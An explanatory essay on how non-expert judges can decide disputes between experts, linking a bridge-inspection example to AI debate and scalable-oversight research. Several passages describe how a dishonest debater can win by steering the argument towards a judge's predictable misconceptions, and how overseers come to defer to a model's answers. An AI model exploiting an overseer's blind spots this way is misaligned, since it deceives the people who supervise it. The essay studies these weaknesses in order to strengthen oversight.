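In a simpler version, a council can show both engineers photographs of cracks from bridges that have since come down and ask which cracks grew. This tests what they have learned from experience without making them explain it, as long as the old cracks resemble the disputed one.

### Beliefs that feel like common sense

Even when an expert can give every step, the judge may reject a true step because it contradicts everyday experience. In *Curvilinear Motion in the Absence of External Forces*, McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) asked university students to draw the paths of moving objects, such as a ball leaving a curved tube that lies flat. The ball goes straight because nothing pushes it sideways once it leaves the tube. More than half of the students, including many who had taken physics courses, had striking misconceptions. A common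 one was that the ball would keep curving.

McCloskey (1983), in *Intuitive Physics*, described a similar mistake about falling objects. About half of the students thought that a ball dropped by someone walking would fall straight down. The ball keeps the walker's forward speed, so if it falls one metre at a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, it lands about 70 centimetres ahead of the point of release.

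Misconceptions are worse for debate than ignorance, because a judge who holds one will be wrong nearly every time, and both debaters can predict the error. Thomas Grundmann notes in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* that laypeople often find true scientific theories completely counterintuitive, so how convincing they find a claim is weak evidence of whether it is true. *AI safety via debate* raised the problem in 2018. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other's reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't.

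Narrowing the dispute doesn't help when the false claim seems obviously true to the judge. Suppose a dishonest engineer argues that welding on plates of stronger steel will protect a girder from fatigue. An honest engineer objects that stronger steel makes little difference in an ordinary welded joint, because cracks start from tiny flaws that the welding leaves. The debate then narrows, as it should, to the claim that a welded joint in stronger steel survives more repeated loading. The claim is short and clear, and the honest engineer knows exactly what is wrong with it, but the judge still finds it obvious and decides for the dishonest engineer.

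The honest engineer's best chance is to offer evidence that doesn't depend on intuition, such as test results for welded joints in both steels. For the falling ball, the judge could drop one while walking across the room. But people rarely think to check what seems obvious to them, so the honest debater has to say early that the intuitive answer is wrong and propose the test before the judge rules.

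### Errors that a debater can predict

Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argued in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026) that debaters can exploit a judge who makes systematic errors by steering the argument towards the judge's blind spots.

A simple calculation shows why predictable errors are so much worse than random ones. Suppose a judge is wrong about 10% of simple claims. If the errors are random, a dishonest debater wins 10% of the time, whichever claim the debate ends on. If the debater can predict the errors and has 20 unrelated claims to choose from, the chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them is

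$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

and the debater will choose that one.

Some of these blind spots, such as susceptibility to rhetoric, are unrelated to physics. In the detective debates of Liu and colleagues, each of the four rhetorical tricks seemed to shift verdicts by 7 to 11 percentage points, though there were too few readers to confirm any of these effects individually. The order of the answers can also affect AI judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger models tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

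Voudouris proposed juries as a partial remedy. A dishonest debater with 20 claims to choose from has an 88% chance of finding one that fools a single judge. If three jurors have unrelated blind spots, the chance of finding a claim that fools most of them is 43%, and with seven jurors it is about 5%. But he warned that a jury can amplify an error its members share, such as the belief that stronger steel solves the problem.

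The evidence for using juries supports only diverse ones. The best evidence comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which tested AI judges that were each instructed to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic. When seven judges based on a mixture of models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. When seven copies of one model did so, their accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that may be due to chance. Using seven judges instead of three made no clear difference.

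The debates pushed these judges further towards what they already believed. In panels of three copies, accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.1% for judges with true beliefs and fell from 10.9% to 3.9% for those with false beliefs. The judges may just have been following their instructions, so people with sincere beliefs might be easier to correct.

Different AI models also share many errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of jurors from the Qwen3 family. By the formula for correlated evidence, seven jurors with a correlation of 0.95 are worth 1.04 independent ones. Juries that mixed model families still did worse than independent jurors would have. People from different trades might do better on some questions, but they would probably share errors about things everyone has grown up seeing, such as falling objects. For the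 dispute about steel, adding one welder to the panel could be more useful than adding five people who have never welded.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (UK AISI, May 2025), Irving proposes changing the rules of debate to deal with the judge's systematic errors. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share $\epsilon$ of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob may choose any set of questions up to that share and change the judge's answers to them however he likes. If both players are perfect, Alice can win only if she has an argument that would survive errors on any such set.

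The rule therefore favours arguments that rest on several independent signs over chains in which every step is necessary. It rejects many true claims in order to protect the judge from false ones.

The share of questions a judge gets wrong depends on which questions are counted. A judge who is wrong about 1% of the questions people normally ask may be wrong about most of the questions that trained debaters choose to end on, since debaters could steer every debate into that 1%. Researchers can record which questions the debaters reach, but they would still have to assume that the judge is usually right about them.

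Irving adapted cross-examination to stop Bob from changing his mind about which answers to reject. A copy of Bob, called Cliff, is saved at the start. Cliff decides whether to reject each answer, and forgets each question before the next. The judge's side samples questions at random to make sure Cliff doesn't reject too many. Irving acknowledged that Cliff might have to work out a lot in advance.

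A reader asked how anyone could set $\epsilon$ without knowing the right answers. One reply was to have teams of experts spend longer on some of the questions. Another was to raise $\epsilon$ until the method stopped being useful, then lower it a little. The same reader pointed out that the questions relevant to one problem may be such a tiny share of all questions that Bob could reject every one of them. This seems a serious problem for a council, because questions about one girder are a very small part of engineering. The council can still use the basic idea without the formal rule. Before acting on a verdict, it can check whether the verdict would hold if any one of the claims the judge accepted were false.

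### Accepting the stronger party's answer

A judge who can't assess an argument may accept the answer of whoever seems to know more. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), one of the best-known successes of AI oversight, reported that people who could talk to an AI model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone, and suggested that questioning the model had helped. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) found signs that the people in that study had deferred to the model in this way.

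Recchia and colleagues found in the transcripts that people who answered factual questions correctly had sent the model fewer messages, 4.5 on average compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. People who sent no messages did best. This suggests a simpler strategy of answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. On questions about long stories, which nobody had time to read, the number of messages made no difference.

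This strategy can beat both partners without anyone assessing an argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of four-choice questions, is right on 95% of those, and guesses the rest. Alone, they get 53%. If the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question, the person who defers to it gets

$$0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 80\%$$

If a better model is right 97% of the time, the same person is right 96.2% of the time, slightly less than the model alone. They also accept every wrong answer the model gives to questions they can't answer themselves, and those are the errors an overseer most needs to catch.

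Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people each answered four difficult two-choice questions after talking to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Half of them also read an AI-written argument for each of the two answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only talked to it were right 69% of the time, so they would have done better to accept its answers. Those who also read the arguments were right 73% of the time, not clearly different from the model alone.

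The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK worked through 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question they:

1. said how likely they thought each answer was;
2. read GPT-4's answer, knowing that the model was right most of the time but not always;
3. gave new probabilities;
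4. spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI;
5. gave their final probabilities.

Half of the participants also received six research suggestions that GPT-4 had written for checking its answer to each question. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. After up to 16 hours of research on each question, participants were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them. Experts who reviewed the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

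Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. But many took their failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation, although they could easily have missed such evidence. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer wrote: "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

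The study didn't test debates in which the two sides answer each other, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Debate has the advantage that a judge can't defer to two advisers who contradict each other, but this advantage disappears if the judge knows, or can guess, which answer the AI would normally give. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people using an oversight method did better than people who only heard a leading AI model argue for its own answer. A council has the same problem if one of its engineers is famous. The clerk could remove the names from the written arguments and reveal them only after the judge has given a provisional verdict.

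### Choosing whom to trust

Deferring to an expert is sensible if the judge can tell which expert deserves it, and Goldman offered his criteria to help judges do that. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024) argues that applying them properly takes the expertise that the novice lacks. For example, agreement among experts is weak evidence unless they are independent. Scientists routinely rely on one another's work, and telling healthy reliance from groupthink takes knowledge of the field. Track records are little help when the experts disagree about what counts as success, as economists and epidemiologists did about lockdowns.

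Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when experts judge questions outside their own field, and they generally regard such judgements as unreliable. Levy thinks a novice who tries to settle a dispute between experts does much the same with even less knowledge. He agrees that people use criteria like Goldman's, often reasonably, but thinks they can only extend trust that people already have. For example, people who trust universities will trust a professor, while those who don't will look for other credentials. The criteria therefore can't help someone who started out trusting the wrong sources. Levy adds that easy checks tend to end disputes quickly, so the disputes that last are mostly ones where such checks don't work.

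A judge without domain knowledge may be able to see that a repair worked, but not whether it was needed. A driver can tell that the new brake pads a mechanic fitted work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a council can see that a repaired bridge is standing, but not whether it would have fallen without the repair.

Grundmann describes a case where laypeople could have worked out which expert to trust. In January 2019 two professors debated on a German talk show whether nitrogen oxides from diesel cars were harmful at levels around the legal limit. Dieter Köhler, a lung specialist, said the danger was exaggerated. He was quick-witted and seemed to have common sense on his side, since smokers inhale far higher concentrations without dying within months. Heinz-Erich Wichmann, an epidemiologist, argued awkwardly and cited one study after another. The audience was baffled,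 and Köhler came across as slightly more convincing. But viewers could have learned from Wikipedia that Wichmann had researched the effects of nitrogen oxides and Köhler never had. Most scientists in the field also agreed with Wichmann.

This doesn't refute Levy, because the check works only for viewers who already trust Wikipedia and the scientific community. Grundmann himself says laypeople have to start from trust in science as an institution. It does show the criteria help people who have that trust but have been distracted by a good performance, as many councillors probably have. But if both engineers have solid records in metal fatigue, looking them up won't show which one is right.

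A long dispute among experts doesn't prove that non-experts have no way to check the claim. Experts disagreed for years about whether Blackbird, a wind-powered vehicle, could travel directly downwind faster than the wind, although anyone with a treadmill and a model cart could have tested the principle.

Levy argues that novices can't assess the disputed question itself, because they would need too much of the experts' training. But he concedes in a footnote that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than finding one, since a judge can build on what the experts agree about. Structured debate relies on that agreement, so his objection is much stronger against choosing an engineer by reputation than against checking a single claim that both engineers have agreed is decisive. The objection is strong again when a layperson can't check the claim, as the freelancers found with surgery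 and contract law.

### What a judge could learn first

*AI safety via debate* suggested that people might learn to judge better through teaching or practice, and that it might be enough for them to know which questions they can't judge with confidence. In the studies of falling and curving balls, many students kept their misconceptions after taking a general physics course, so such a course would probably be a poor use of a councillor's time. A short lesson about the dispute itself seems more promising. It could cover what the main terms mean, what the instruments measure, and which everyday intuitions are wrong in this case.

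The two engineers could write the lesson together, and each could add ten questions with settled answers that laypeople often get wrong. If the judge gets three of the twenty wrong, the engineers explain those three again. If the judge still can't see why stronger steel doesn't help, the debate shouldn't end on a claim about stronger steel unless there are test results to consult. The questions would also give a rough idea of the judge's error rate. Because the opposing engineers chose them, they should be closer to the claims that decide a debate than random questions would be.

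Liu and colleagues suggest that judges could also use a checklist to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections separately before deciding. Little direct evidence supports either the lesson or the checklist. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five bottlenecks in supervising AI, including biased judgement and the limits of what non-experts can verify. They say that researchers have barely examined the psychology of the human judgements involved.

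In an afternoon, a judge can probably learn a dozen terms and correct a few mistaken intuitions, but can't gain the experience of someone who has seen 2,000 cracked welds. If the decisive claim depends on that kind of experience, the council should ask both engineers to agree on a third who has it, and ask her about that claim only.
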